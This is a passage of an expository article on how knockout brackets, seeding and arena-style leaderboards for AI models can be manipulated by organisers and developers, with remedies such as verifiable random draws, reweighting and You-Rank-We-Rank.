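With a fixed bracket, x has to win two coin flips in a row, so the figure is 1/4, or 8/32.

With honest seeds, chosen by number of wins with ties broken at random, x can be made to win with probability 12/32, which is 1/32 lower than with a free draw. The seeding stops x from winning where a free draw would not only when x is in a three-way cycle, all three members beat the fourth model, and the tie-break makes the other two the seeds. x is in such a cycle in 3/32 of tables and is not seeded in a third of those cases.

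| Rule | x has a winning bracket | Average number of models that can be made to win |
|---|---|---|
| Free draw | 13/32 | 1.625 |
| Two honest seeds | 12/32 | 1.5 |
| Two random seeds | 11/32 | 1.375 |
| Fixed bracket | 8/32 | 1 |

In a field of four, honest seeds restrict the organiser slightly less than random ones, because a model must beat two of the other three to have any winning bracket, and a model that does so is usually a seed. A field this small also has no weak favourites for honest seeding to stop.

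### False seeds

In the eight-model example, x wins only if the weak models a2, a3 and a4 are in its half and a1 and the three b's are in the other. The two-seed rule puts the seeds in opposite halves, so it rules out these brackets only when both seeds would have to share a half, as the honest seeds, a1 and one of the b's, would. If the organiser instead names x as the second seed, the rule allows 180 brackets, including all nine in which x wins.

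The false seed could be a2 instead of x, though a2 has only one win and x has four. Of the 28 possible pairs of seeds, 16 put one seed in each of the two groups, so drawing the seeds at random would allow the fix four times in seven.

With four seeds, each half of the bracket must contain two of them. To make x win, the organiser then has to seed both x and one of a2, a3 and a4. If a1 is seeded first, x second, b1 third and a2 fourth, x wins in 4 of the 48 valid brackets.

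We can measure the size of the lie by counting the pairs of models that the false ranking puts in the wrong order. A pair with equal wins doesn't count, whichever order it is in. The next table gives the smallest number of wrongly ordered pairs that lets x win.

| Rule | Wrongly ordered pairs needed, of 28 | Valid brackets x then wins |
|---|---|---|
| No seeds | 0 | 9 of 315 |
| Two seeds | 3 | 9 of 180 |
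| Four seeds | 5 | 4 of 48 |
| Snooker rule | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Every place fixed by rank | 8 | 1 of 1 |

For the fixed bracket, one ranking that makes x win is a1, x, a2, b1, b2, a3, a4, b3. It puts a model with one win third and a model with five wins last, which anyone with the win table would question. Stricter rules therefore make false seeding easier to spot, but they also make it more effective. With two false seeds, the organiser still has to control the draw, because a random draw would give x only a 5% chance, whereas the false ranking alone makes x the winner when the rules fix every place.

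Promoting x to second place takes much less. x has four wins and the b's have five each, so if the preliminary tests wrongly gave x a win over b1, x would tie with b2 and b3 for second. With 25 votes per pair, each going to the better model with probability 0.58, at least one of x's three losses would turn into a win about half the time. Other errors would often cancel the gain, but an organiser who could rerun the tests could do so until the results were favourable.

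In other fields the organiser doesn't need a wrong result to pick the winner. In the earlier four-model field, A, B and C form a cycle, and whichever of them starts against D wins the knockout. The three tie on two wins each, so any order of them is consistent with the results. If the rule fixes the bracket as 1 against 4 and 2 against 3, the first seed starts against D, so whoever breaks the tie decides the winner. Under the two-seed rule, the organiser could still choose between the top two seeds when making the draw. A fully fixed bracket removes that choice, so the ranking alone decides the winner.

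### Seeds from preliminary matches

When preliminary matches set the seeds, entrants can influence their own rank, and a higher rank isn't always better. In a fixed bracket for eight, ranks 4, 5 and 8 are in the same half as the first seed. If the first seed always wins and the other seven models are equal, the models at those three ranks never reach the final, while those at ranks 2, 3, 6 and 7 each reach it one time in four. A developer that cared about finishing second would therefore prefer rank 6 to rank 4.

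American college basketball has a similar pattern. Devriesere and colleagues report that 10th and 11th seeds typically get further than 8th and 9th seeds. The 8th and 9th seeds have easier first games, but the winner of their game almost certainly meets the top seed next.

Zhou (2020), in *Best Strategy for Each Team in The Regular Season to Win Champion*, analysed four teams that play a round robin for seeds and then a knockout, and found cases in which a team does best by losing a match on purpose. *Opponent choice in tournaments* also lists the incentive to shirk among the defects of the conventional bracket. Sweden's ice hockey team was accused of losing on purpose at the 2006 Winter Olympics, where losing lowered its seeding but did not keep it out of the quarter-finals. *The "No Justice in the Universe" phenomenon* (2018) leaves open whether the team meant to lose, but says it seems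 to have benefited. It adds that high-profile accusations of this kind are rare.

A developer could do the same with less risk of exposure. If it runs its model on its own servers, it could lower the model's reasoning effort during the preliminary tests and restore it for the knockout. A developer that owns both x and b1 could instead have b1 lose to x on purpose in the preliminary round. x then ties for second place, and a heavy defeat might settle the tie-break too. x can then win the knockout without meeting b1, so there is no second match to suggest that b1 lost the first on purpose.

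### Seeds from earlier ratings

Ratings from before the event are harder to change at short notice, but they may not match the head-to-head results that decide a knockout. In Mattei and Walsh's tennis data, Federer won half of all the brackets, yet the tour ranking placed him fifth among the sixteen players, so seeding by that ranking would have left him out of the top four seeds. The low ranking may have been reasonable, because lifetime records favour a veteran over players in better current form.

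In *The efficacy of tournament designs*, Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021) simulated tournaments of 32 players to estimate how much such errors reduce the benefit of seeding. They measured how closely the final order matched the players' true strength. With seeds in exactly the right order, accuracy improved by up to 10%. With realistic errors, taken from the gap between chess players' ratings and their results in six tournaments, it improved by at most 3%. They didn't study a dishonest organiser, so these figures don't measure protection against fixing, but they weaken the other argument for seeding, that it helps an honest tournament rank its entrants.

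Entrants can also raise a rating by choosing their matches. FIFA seeded teams for the 2018 World Cup by their average points per game, which gave friendlies less weight than other matches. According to SBS's *FIFA rankings 'loophole' likely to disappear after World Cup draw*, teams that played few friendlies, such as Poland and Switzerland, benefited. IBTimes UK reports that Poland went a year without friendlies and played its next two, a draw and a loss, in November 2017, after FIFA had settled the seeding. Poland was among the top eight seeds. Developers can also inflate arena ratings, partly by choosing which models to enter.

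A less obvious problem arises when an event takes its entrants from one competition and its seeds from older ratings. A team sure to qualify may then gain by losing to a low-rated opponent, if the loss helps that opponent qualify in place of a higher-rated team. *A paradox of tournament seeding* (Csató, 2020) gives an example from the qualifiers for the same World Cup. If a few other results had been different, Uruguay would have gained by losing to Paraguay, because the loss would have kept out Peru, which had a higher rating, and moved Uruguay from the third group of seeds to the second. At the real World Cup, seven of the eight teams in the second group got through the group stage, compared with two of the eight in the third. Csató concedes that such chances rarely arise in time for a team to plan around them. But a model knockout that took the top eight from a new leaderboard and seeded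 them by an old rating would have the same flaw.

Csató's remedy is to seed each qualifier by the highest rating among the teams that finished below it. Within one qualifying competition, the seeds then follow the finishing order, so no team can improve its seed by losing. The rule wouldn't remove Sweden's incentive, because Sweden seems to have gained from a lower seed.

### Seeds from the organiser's judgement

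A committee chooses and seeds the teams for the American college basketball championship. Coleman, DuMond and Lynch (2010), in *Evidence of bias in NCAA tournament selection and seeding*, examined 910 teams from the ten tournaments from 1999 to 2008. They found substantial evidence of bias towards teams with some form of representation on the committee and towards teams from the larger conferences. Douglas, in *Committee Bias and Market Inefficiency, Evidence from the NCAA Men’s Basketball Tournament*, also found bias in the seeding, some of which betting markets failed to correct.

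Neither result proves that the committee rigged a bracket. Russell and van Beek read the first study as attributing the bias partly to a gap between teams' perceived and actual strength. But the committee still resembles a sponsor that seeds its own model, because in both cases people connected to an entrant judge its strength, and their bias can change the matchups even if it isn't deliberate.

An organiser can also influence the seeds by choosing what to measure, as in the poker example. If x won its four matches by wide margins and lost its three narrowly, a ranking by total margin could put it second even with every result recorded accurately. Russell and van Beek suggest checking an organiser's seeds against an independent ranking, but warn that the check depends on the quality of that ranking. An organiser with a defensible measure can justify the seeds to most auditors. A one-off model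 knockout also provides only one set of seeds to examine, whereas Coleman and colleagues could compare ten years of decisions by the same committee.

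## Choosing opponents where models are rated and not eliminated

Somebody still has to decide which models take part in an arena and how often each pair meets, even though there is no bracket. In the long run, how often pairs meet affects the ratings only if the results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, the choice of entrants affects them too. A developer can also use extra entries to benefit from luck.

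### How the mix of opponents affects a score

A Bradley–Terry fit adjusts the scores until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For model i, the condition is

wins of i = the sum over all opponents j of (matches between i and j) × P(i beats j)

where P comes from the difference between the two scores. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so that a set of true scores gives the real win rate of every pair. In a large sample, i then wins the predicted share of its matches against each opponent, and the true scores meet the condition however many matches each pair plays. A developer gains nothing on average by having its model meet weak opponents, because the formula already expects the model to beat them.

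The schedule affects how precise the ratings are. A match gives the most information about two models' relative strength when either could win. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's chance of winning. That is 0.25 for equal models and 0.083 for models 400 rating points apart, so one even match is about as informative as three lopsided ones. There may still be too few votes to separate the leaders. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, on which the top model's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

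No set of scores can represent a cycle, so when the results contain one, the fitted scores can only approximate them, and the pairs that meet most often affect the fit most. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each 70% of the time. The table gives the fitted scores for three schedules of 150 matches, assuming every pair's results match these rates exactly.

| x–y matches | y–z matches | x–z matches | x's lead over y | x's lead over z |
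|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 80 | 50 | 20 | 78 points | 116 points |
| 75 | 75 | 0 | 147 points | 294 points |

With equal schedules, every model wins half its matches and the three tie. In the second schedule, x meets y four times as often as it meets z. Here x wins 62 of its 100 matches, y wins 59 of 130, and z wins 29 of 70. The fitted scores give x a 66% chance of beating z, although x actually beats z 30% of the time. In the third schedule, x and z never meet, so nothing in the data contradicts the inference that x is far stronger than z.

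Collecting more votes doesn't correct this, because more matches in the same proportions would give the same scores with narrower margins of error. Rotating the schedule would make y or z the leader instead. Whoever sets the schedule can therefore choose the leader, much as the draw determined the champion in the four-model knockout with a cycle.

A 70% cycle is much stronger than any that pooled votes seem to contain. If each model in the cycle beat the next only 55% of the time, the second schedule would put x about 19 points above y and 28 above z. Gaps of that size could still move a model several places in a ranking where many models have similar scores.

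*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) searched for the smallest number of extra matches that would change first place. In one version, the search chooses only the pairings, and the model with the higher current score wins every added match. Nine added matches changed the leader on a set of 57,477 Arena votes, which suggests that the top two were almost level. Four of the six other datasets, including votes on vision and web-development tasks, kept the same leader even when the added matches came to 5% of the data.

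The figure of nine probably overstates what control over pairings can do by itself. A rule that the higher-scored model always wins gives that model more wins than the formula predicts, which raises its score. Real votes between two close models would split almost evenly.

### Correcting for unequal schedules

Arena has not given its models equal schedules. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million matches up to April 2025. They found that between January and March 2025, Google and OpenAI each had a model that played in 34% of matches on its busiest day, while no model from the startup Reka played in more than 3.3% on any day. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere has models on Arena.

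LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, promising improvements but disputing several findings. It confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Under its similar policy of April 2026, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with increases for new and leading ones (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The company says that its reweighting of the votes keeps the scores unbiased, however it sets those chances.

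Sargent and colleagues describe a form of this reweighting in which each vote counts in inverse proportion to the probability that the platform would pick that pair. In the second schedule above, an x–z vote would count four times as much as an x–y vote, so all three pairs would have the same total weight and the three models would tie again. The method also works when the platform chooses pairs adaptively, based on earlier votes, as long as the probabilities used for each choice are known and eventually stabilize.

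They tested this in a simulation with ten models and 10,000 matches per run, using a program that scores answers in place of human voters. One sampling rule picked pairs from the current top five nine times in ten. Another, modelled on Arena's, also favoured leading models. They computed intervals that should contain the true gap between two models 90% of the time. Without reweighting, the intervals for the pair with the worst coverage contained the gap only 40% of the time under the first rule and 72% under the second. Reweighting raised both figures to 88%.

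Reweighting also makes the scores noisier, because a few votes on rarely shown pairs carry a lot of weight. Sargent and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a judge model's predictions, and use the human votes to correct the judge's bias. This cut the mean squared error by 30–36% compared with reweighting alone, depending on the sampling rule. They also cite Gu and colleagues (2026), whose method lets a platform check an adaptively collected ranking at any time without invalidating the result.

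Weighting can't correct for pairs that are never matched. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of appearing falls to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate its win rate at the usual speed, even if it also uses a judge model. A platform that wants dependable scores therefore has to keep showing every pair occasionally.

Retiring a model ends all its matches at once. Singh and colleagues tracked 243 public models and found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in matches, while the official list of retired models had 47. They then simulated retirement with four models and two kinds of task, drawing later matches mostly from the second kind. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others, because its old results no longer reflected how it would perform on the current mix of tasks.

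Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every vote that involved the most influential model in the Arena data, which took part in 6.2% of the matches. Without those votes, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one by 10 places. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of comparisons with expert judges, the same test changed no model's rank.

After the dispute, Arena promised to be clearer about model retirements, and it now keeps a public list of every model it has withdrawn from anonymous matches. It still decides which models to retire, and the reasons it lists include a newer model in the same series and cheaper, better models from several other developers.

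### Adding models to help another one

Reweighting evens out the matches among the models that enter, but it doesn't correct for which models enter. Suppose x, y and z play equal schedules, and somebody enters a copy of y. x then has two opponents that it usually beats and one that it usually loses to, while z has two that it usually loses to. With 100 matches per pair, x wins 170 of its 300 matches, each copy of y wins 150 and z wins 130. x's fitted score is 35 points higher than that of either y. Ten added copies would increase the lead to 112 points. Reweighting by the chance of selection would not change these scores, because every pair already meets equally often.

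If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the added copies would not change the gap between x and z in a large sample. They change it here because x does better against y, and z does worse, than any set of scores can explain.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, call this tactic strategic nomination and trace it to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it. Under this rule, a candidate's supporters can help it by nominating others that lose to it but beat its main rival. Hays and colleagues include a proof that, when all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry scores give the same ranking as Borda totals, which here are total wins. They warn that the two rankings may differ when some pairs meet more often than others, as on Arena. The Borda count therefore explains why arenas are vulnerable,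 but doesn't predict exactly how much a given model would gain.

Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to measure how far adding copies of other models could raise a chosen model's rank. For each model they wanted to promote, they tried adding up to ten copies of each other model and kept the choice that helped most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. The easiest models to move were just below a cluster of slightly higher-rated ones, where a few more points can raise a model many places.

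The largest gains are probably overestimated, because the researchers assumed that each copy would repeat the original's results. The 55 models form 1,485 pairs with an average of 67 votes each, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Repeating a model's results ten times also repeats the luck in them, and picking the most helpful model out of 54 favours lucky results. Real copies would play new matches, in which most of that luck would average out.

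Larger datasets should reduce the problem, but the experiments can't show by how much. Fleisig and colleagues found that nomination worked slightly better as the data grew. But to go beyond 100,000 votes, they resampled the votes they already had, which keeps the same lucky results. They expect their findings to apply best to smaller leaderboards, such as Arena's rankings for code and search. The main text leaderboard, by comparison, has more than five million votes.

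They also looked for such effects among models already on the leaderboard, with no added copies. Including or leaving out a whole family of models, such as Claude or Gemma, moved some other models by up to four places. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because one of them had played 14,000 matches, more than any other model. Removing the same number of matches at random produced part of this movement but not all of it. Two models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Claude family, each ranked two places higher when the rest of their family was present. So a developer that releases many models may raise or lower the rankings of some of them without intending to.

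To do this deliberately, a developer needs suitable copies. It can copy its own models or any model with public weights, but for a rival's private model it would need a good imitation. The simplest defence is for the platform to refuse large batches of similar models.

Fleisig and colleagues also propose changing the fit. Their method first ranks the models by head-to-head results, then gives every win by the model at rank r the weight

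(1 − β) + β/r

This is the ordinary fit when β = 0 and resembles a voting rule used in Nauru when β = 1. Under the Nauru rule, a first place is worth one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point. Researchers have documented strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and found the tactic much less effective in Nauru.

| β | Largest gain from ten copies | Average gain | Rank correlation with the ordinary fit |
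|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain to 8 places but leaves the average gain slightly higher than before. The weighting also distorts the scores. At this setting, the first-ranked model's wins have a weight of 1 and the second-ranked model's wins a weight of 0.625. If the two had split their matches evenly, those matches alone would put the first model 82 points ahead. A small lead in the preliminary ranking could become a large lead in the final one. A platform might prefer β = 0.5, which lowers both the largest and the average gain and stays closer to the ordinary ranking.

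### Private variants and the best of many scores

Extra entries can also help a developer when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because every score contains some luck. If a developer tests several equally good models and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Developers could withdraw unwanted variants without making their scores public. To measure the benefit of testing several variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

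They also simulated the gain from keeping the best of many variants, but they report its size inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation for identical models gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores exceeds the average by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points.

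When variants differ in quality, the best score will be further above the average, but part of that lead reflects the difference in quality. Arena defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model. But a developer that can test 27 candidates on the platform's own visitors has an advantage over one that has to choose without such a test.

Arena also correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Each margin was about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. But readers of a leaderboard look at ranks, and four other models ranked between the copies purely by chance.

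The two sides also disagreed about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several at once. Arena answered that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine models in 2025.

Under the 2026 policy, any developer may test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and may withdraw them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers a mode for AI agents, repeats this permission. The researchers had asked for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published.

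In 2025, Arena planned to mark a new model's score as provisional only if the platform had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. Its 2026 policy goes further and applies a similar label to every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, until enough fresh votes have come in. Fresh votes dilute the luck in the earlier ones, but leaving the earlier votes out of the public score would remove that luck immediately.

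### Public clones and You-Rank-We-Rank

Fresh votes don't solve the problem if a developer publicly releases several copies of a model, because each copy collects its own votes and the developer can advertise whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues studied this case under assumptions favourable to Arena, with a correct Bradley–Terry model and the same number of votes for every pair.

Hays and colleagues separate two effects of adding a clone. The clone's votes give the developer another chance of a lucky score. The clone is also a new competitor, and matches against it change every model's fitted score a little, in either direction. This second effect shrinks as the numbers of models and votes grow. They prove that with enough of both, a developer gains by cloning any model that has a reasonable chance of topping a leaderboard the developer cares about, unless one of the developer's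 models is almost certain to come first anyway.

A developer can gain a lot by entering copies of its model when all the models are equally good. If ten developers each enter one model, each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies and the others still enter one each, it owns ten of the nineteen models and its chance rises to 53%.

For a more realistic estimate, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single clone and counted the better result. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards, such as coding, where each pair had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing, partly because fewer models have similar scores there.

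The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each developer to rank its own models. The platform fits scores as usual. If one or more models that the developer ranked above a given model have lower fitted scores, the platform lowers that model's score to the lowest of them.

The identical copies that scored 1069 and 1052 show how this works. If their developer had ranked the luckier copy first, the scores would stand and its best score would be 1069. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would get 1052. The developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so its best score averages 1060.5. A single copy would also average 1060.5, so the second one brings no benefit.

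The guarantee is approximate. Hays and colleagues prove that for any gain, however small, with enough models and enough votes per pair, no developer can gain more than that by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. The platform doesn't need to detect clones, which would be difficult if a developer altered each copy slightly. In the simulations, cloning brought almost no benefit under this rule, although a few models still rose by about two places through the new-competitor effect.

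The method can also make the ranking more accurate, because developers know something about their own models. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the largest error in any score can't increase. In simulations where developers made ranking mistakes, the leaderboards were still usually closer to the truth than ordinary ones. This advantage disappeared only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the developers' rankings was about as large as the number of models.

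A developer may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model has a chance of topping a leaderboard. If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open-weight model's standing too. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another version of the rule ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models, so a false ranking can't distort the result permanently.

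Live arenas create a further problem, because models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a clone, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one got a lucky score. The guarantee doesn't cover this, and Hays and colleagues leave it to future work. A platform could partly prevent it by not letting developers rank a new model above an older one, but this would penalise real improvements.

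You-Rank-We-Rank also does nothing about copies that a developer enters as convenient opponents. If x's developer enters ten copies of y and ranks x first, the rule does not change x's fitted score, and x keeps the 112-point lead it gained from the copies.

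## Draws and formats that take the choice away

An evaluator can also draw the bracket at random or use a format without one, so that the organiser doesn't choose the pairings. Some of these safeguards take more resources than others, and some leave the organiser with more control than they seem to.

### A random draw that outsiders can check

In the eight-model example, a random draw cuts x's chance of winning from certainty to 1 in 35, because the three weak a's then land in its half only by luck. The draw needs no extra matches, but the strongest model, a1, wins only 68.6% of the time. If honest ranks fix every place instead, a1 always wins.

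The organiser has to settle the entries and seeds before the draw. If it could withdraw one model afterwards and give that model's opponent a bye, x could also win whenever its half contained one b and two weak a's. The organiser would withdraw the b, and a1 would win the other half. There are nine such halves, so x's chance would rise from 1 in 35 to 10 in 35, or 29%.

An organiser who can redraw in private until the result suits them defeats the safeguard completely. Getting a bracket that x wins takes 35 attempts on average, which a program can make in a fraction of a second. Even one optional redraw raises x's chance from 2.9% to 5.6%, and it adds more to a strong favourite's chance, raising a1's from 68.6% to 90.1%.

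The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a procedure that avoids most of these problems. It picks members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers, using a method that Eastlake (2004) set out in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*. In *Nomcom 2007-8* (2007), an announcement dated 6 July, the committee's chair listed 108 volunteers in numbered order, declared the numbering final, and gave the method, the sources of randomness and the date of the draw, which was a week later.

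The organiser of a knockout could publish a numbered list of entrants and their seeds, along with the program that turns a random number into a bracket. It would also promise to use a number that nobody can know yet, such as the result of next week's national lottery. Anyone could then run the program and check the bracket. The numbering has to be final because an organiser who could reorder the list after the lottery could choose the bracket.

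The IETF's 2006 selection shows how an honest organiser can end up redrawing. After the draw, the chair noticed that the list included an ineligible person. The draw hadn't picked that person, but the chair decided to run it again with new random inputs. In the email thread *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here* (2006), Brian Carpenter defended the reset as the only way to be certain that the selection was unbiased. One reply objected that the process only works if the organiser has no freedom of choice, and asked for a written procedure for exceptions. Another message pointed out that the program produces spare numbers, so the next volunteer can replace anyone ineligible.

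For a knockout, the objectors' approach is safer, because a redraw lets the organiser choose between two known results. The organiser could name reserve models in advance, preferably strong ones, so that withdrawing a rival wouldn't make the favourite's route through the bracket easier.

An organiser could instead choose the bracket and publish it before anyone has the win table, so that it can't exploit the results. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer has already run a private round robin. A random draw stops even an organiser who knows the whole table from fixing the bracket.

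### Losing on purpose after the draw

A developer with two models in the field can have one lose to the other on purpose, even when the draw is random. In *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) worked out how much this can raise the chance that one of the two wins the tournament. In a random knockout, the gain is never more than 1/3. Any format that always crowns a model that beats all the others allows a gain of at least 1/3 in some cases. For example, when three models beat each other in a cycle, some pair has at most a 2/3 chance of supplying the winner. A developer who owns that pair can fix their match so that one of them beats both other models and is certain to win.

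Suppose one developer owns both x and a1. Under a random draw, x or a1 wins 225 of the 315 brackets, or 71.4%. If x always loses to a1 on purpose, a1 beats everyone and wins every bracket, so the developer's chance of winning rises by 28.6 percentage points.

Once the bracket is public, the developer knows whether losing on purpose will help. In 90 of the 315 brackets, x and a1 meet before the final and a b goes on to win. In these brackets, losing on purpose turns certain defeat into certain victory. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the bracket as late as possible. An organiser can do this and still keep the draw verifiable by announcing the method early and holding the draw just before the first match.

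Uncertain results make the tactic less useful. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, proved a tighter limit for random knockouts. If every model's chance of winning every match is within ε of one half, two models can gain at most

ε/3 + 2ε²/3

When the better model wins at most 58% of the time, the limit is 3.1 percentage points. At 70%, it is 9.3 points. When results are certain, ε is one half and the limit is 1/3 again.

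### Round robins and the Swiss system

A round robin has no bracket to fix. In the eight-model example, x finishes only fifth, with four wins. With n models, a round robin needs n/2 times as many pairings as a knockout, so eight models need 28 pairings instead of seven, and 64 models need 2,016 instead of 63.

With a fixed number of votes, a round robin gives each pairing fewer votes than a knockout does. In an eight-model knockout, 707 votes allow 101 per match, but in a round robin they allow only about 25 per pair. However, in their simulations of 32-player tournaments, Sziklai and colleagues found that comparing the same pairs repeatedly was an inefficient way to improve the ranking. A round robin also produces the full win table, which outsiders need in order to check the result.

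The organiser still chooses the entrants. If it leaves out all three b's, x wins every match. If it leaves out only two, x ties for first with a1 and the remaining b. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues limited Game Arena's round robins to ten models from five laboratories so that each pair could play enough games. That is a sensible reason, but with any such limit, someone has to decide which models to include.

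Ranking by number of wins is also highly vulnerable to deliberate losses. Suppose seven models each beat three others, and a random tie-break picks the winner. Any two models have a 2/7 chance of including the winner. If the one that would have beaten the other deliberately loses, the other finishes first alone with four wins, and the pair's chance rises by 71 percentage points to 100%. Schneider and colleagues show that the gain can approach 100 points in large fields, compared with at most 33 in a random knockout. An evaluator who lets developers enter several models therefore has a reason to prefer the knockout.

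The Swiss system, which pairs models with similar records, needs fewer matches than a full round robin. Sziklai and colleagues compared a five-round Swiss tournament with a knockout in which losers played on for the lower places. Both used 80 matches, and the Swiss tournament put fewer pairs of players in the wrong order in 56–94% of simulations, depending on the assumed win probabilities.

The Swiss system protects first place less. With eight models and three rounds, four models have one win after round one, two of these have two wins after round two, and one finishes with three, so the winner has effectively won a knockout. An organiser who chooses the pairings among models with equal records can therefore make x win as before, by pairing it so that it beats a2, then a3, then a1.

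A fourth round would partly undo this. x would have to play one of the b's and would lose, leaving x, a1 and that b tied on three wins. The tie-break would then decide the winner.

### Many draws instead of one

Drawing a new random bracket for every prompt, as Arena-Lite does, averages out the luck of the draw. If the eight-model table holds on all 500 prompts, x wins about 14 of the 500 knockouts and 400 of its roughly 886 matches. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled matches ranks x fifth, as in the round robin.

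If the organiser uses x's best bracket for all 500 prompts, x wins all 1,500 of its matches. The fit then puts x first, since any finite score would predict some losses. x never meets a b, so the data contain no evidence against its lead, and adding more prompts would only make the ranking look more certain. A program could reuse one bracket by accident if it resets its random-number generator before each shuffle.

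Repeating the whole evaluation and publishing the best run helps x much less than redrawing a single bracket. Even in the best of 1,000 runs, x would probably win only about 27 of the 500 knockouts.

Son and colleagues pool the matches, assuming that a pair's win rate doesn't depend on the prompt. Their main experiment produced an average of 53 judgements for each of the 171 pairs of models, with more for strong models because they are eliminated later. The developer can still choose prompts that suit its own model, and repeating the random draw doesn't correct for that.

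### Double elimination

In double elimination, a model is out only after two losses. *The structure, efficacy, and manipulation of double-elimination tournaments* (Stanton and Williams, 2013) describes the format as two linked knockouts. Every model starts in the winners' bracket and moves to the losers' bracket after its first loss there. The winners of the two brackets meet in a final. A rule called the link function determines where each model enters the losers' bracket. There is no standard link function, so the organiser may have an extra choice to exploit.

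Double elimination does not prevent the fix in the eight-model example, whatever the link function. In each of x's nine winning brackets, x beats a1 in the last match of the winners' bracket. Then a1 moves to the losers' bracket, beats its opponent there and loses to x again in the final.

x doesn't gain any winning brackets either. If a1 wins the winners' bracket, all three b's are in the losers' bracket without the one model outside their group that can beat them, so a b wins it. If a b wins the winners' bracket, x would lose to it in the final.

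Double elimination does help a1. In the 90 brackets where it loses to x early, a1 can return through the losers' bracket and beat a b model in the final, unless it meets x again on the way. Its chance of winning under a random draw could rise from 68.6% to as much as 97.1%. The format protects the best model from an unlucky draw, but it doesn't prevent someone from rigging the draw.

Aziz and colleagues proved that fixing double elimination is NP-complete for any link function and any shape of losers' bracket. In the tables they construct for the proof, one model loses only to the favourite, so the favourite has to beat it twice to win, as in the example.

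Players can also lose on purpose in this format, and Stanton and Williams show that a group of players can improve its chances that way. Russell and Walsh (2009), in *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions*, prove that a program can determine in polynomial time whether a group of fixed size can produce the winner it wants. So the calculation is easy if one developer enters only a few models.

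### Redundancy

In June 2025, Efremenko, Molter and Zehavi (2025), in *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy*, studied how to protect a knockout against someone who reverses match results. They enlarge the bracket and let each model start from several places. Suppose one model beats all the others, and call the matches between any starting place and the end of the final a run. The strongest model still wins if a manipulator reverses up to k results in every run, and the enlarged bracket needs at most

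⌈1.44 log2 n⌉ + 3k

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. As k grows, the share of false results that the format can tolerate in each run approaches one third.

The construction comes from a method for sending messages over an unreliable line. The winner's path, traced back from the final, can be written as a string of 0s and 1s that records whether it came from the left or right side of each match. Reversing a result changes one digit. In the communication method, the sender can see which digits arrived wrong and sends two 1s in a row to cancel an error. The enlarged bracket has extra branches that cancel reversed results in the same way. Since 11 marks an error, the strings that name the starting places can't contain it. This leaves fewer names of each length, so the names have to be longer, which explains the factor of 1.44.

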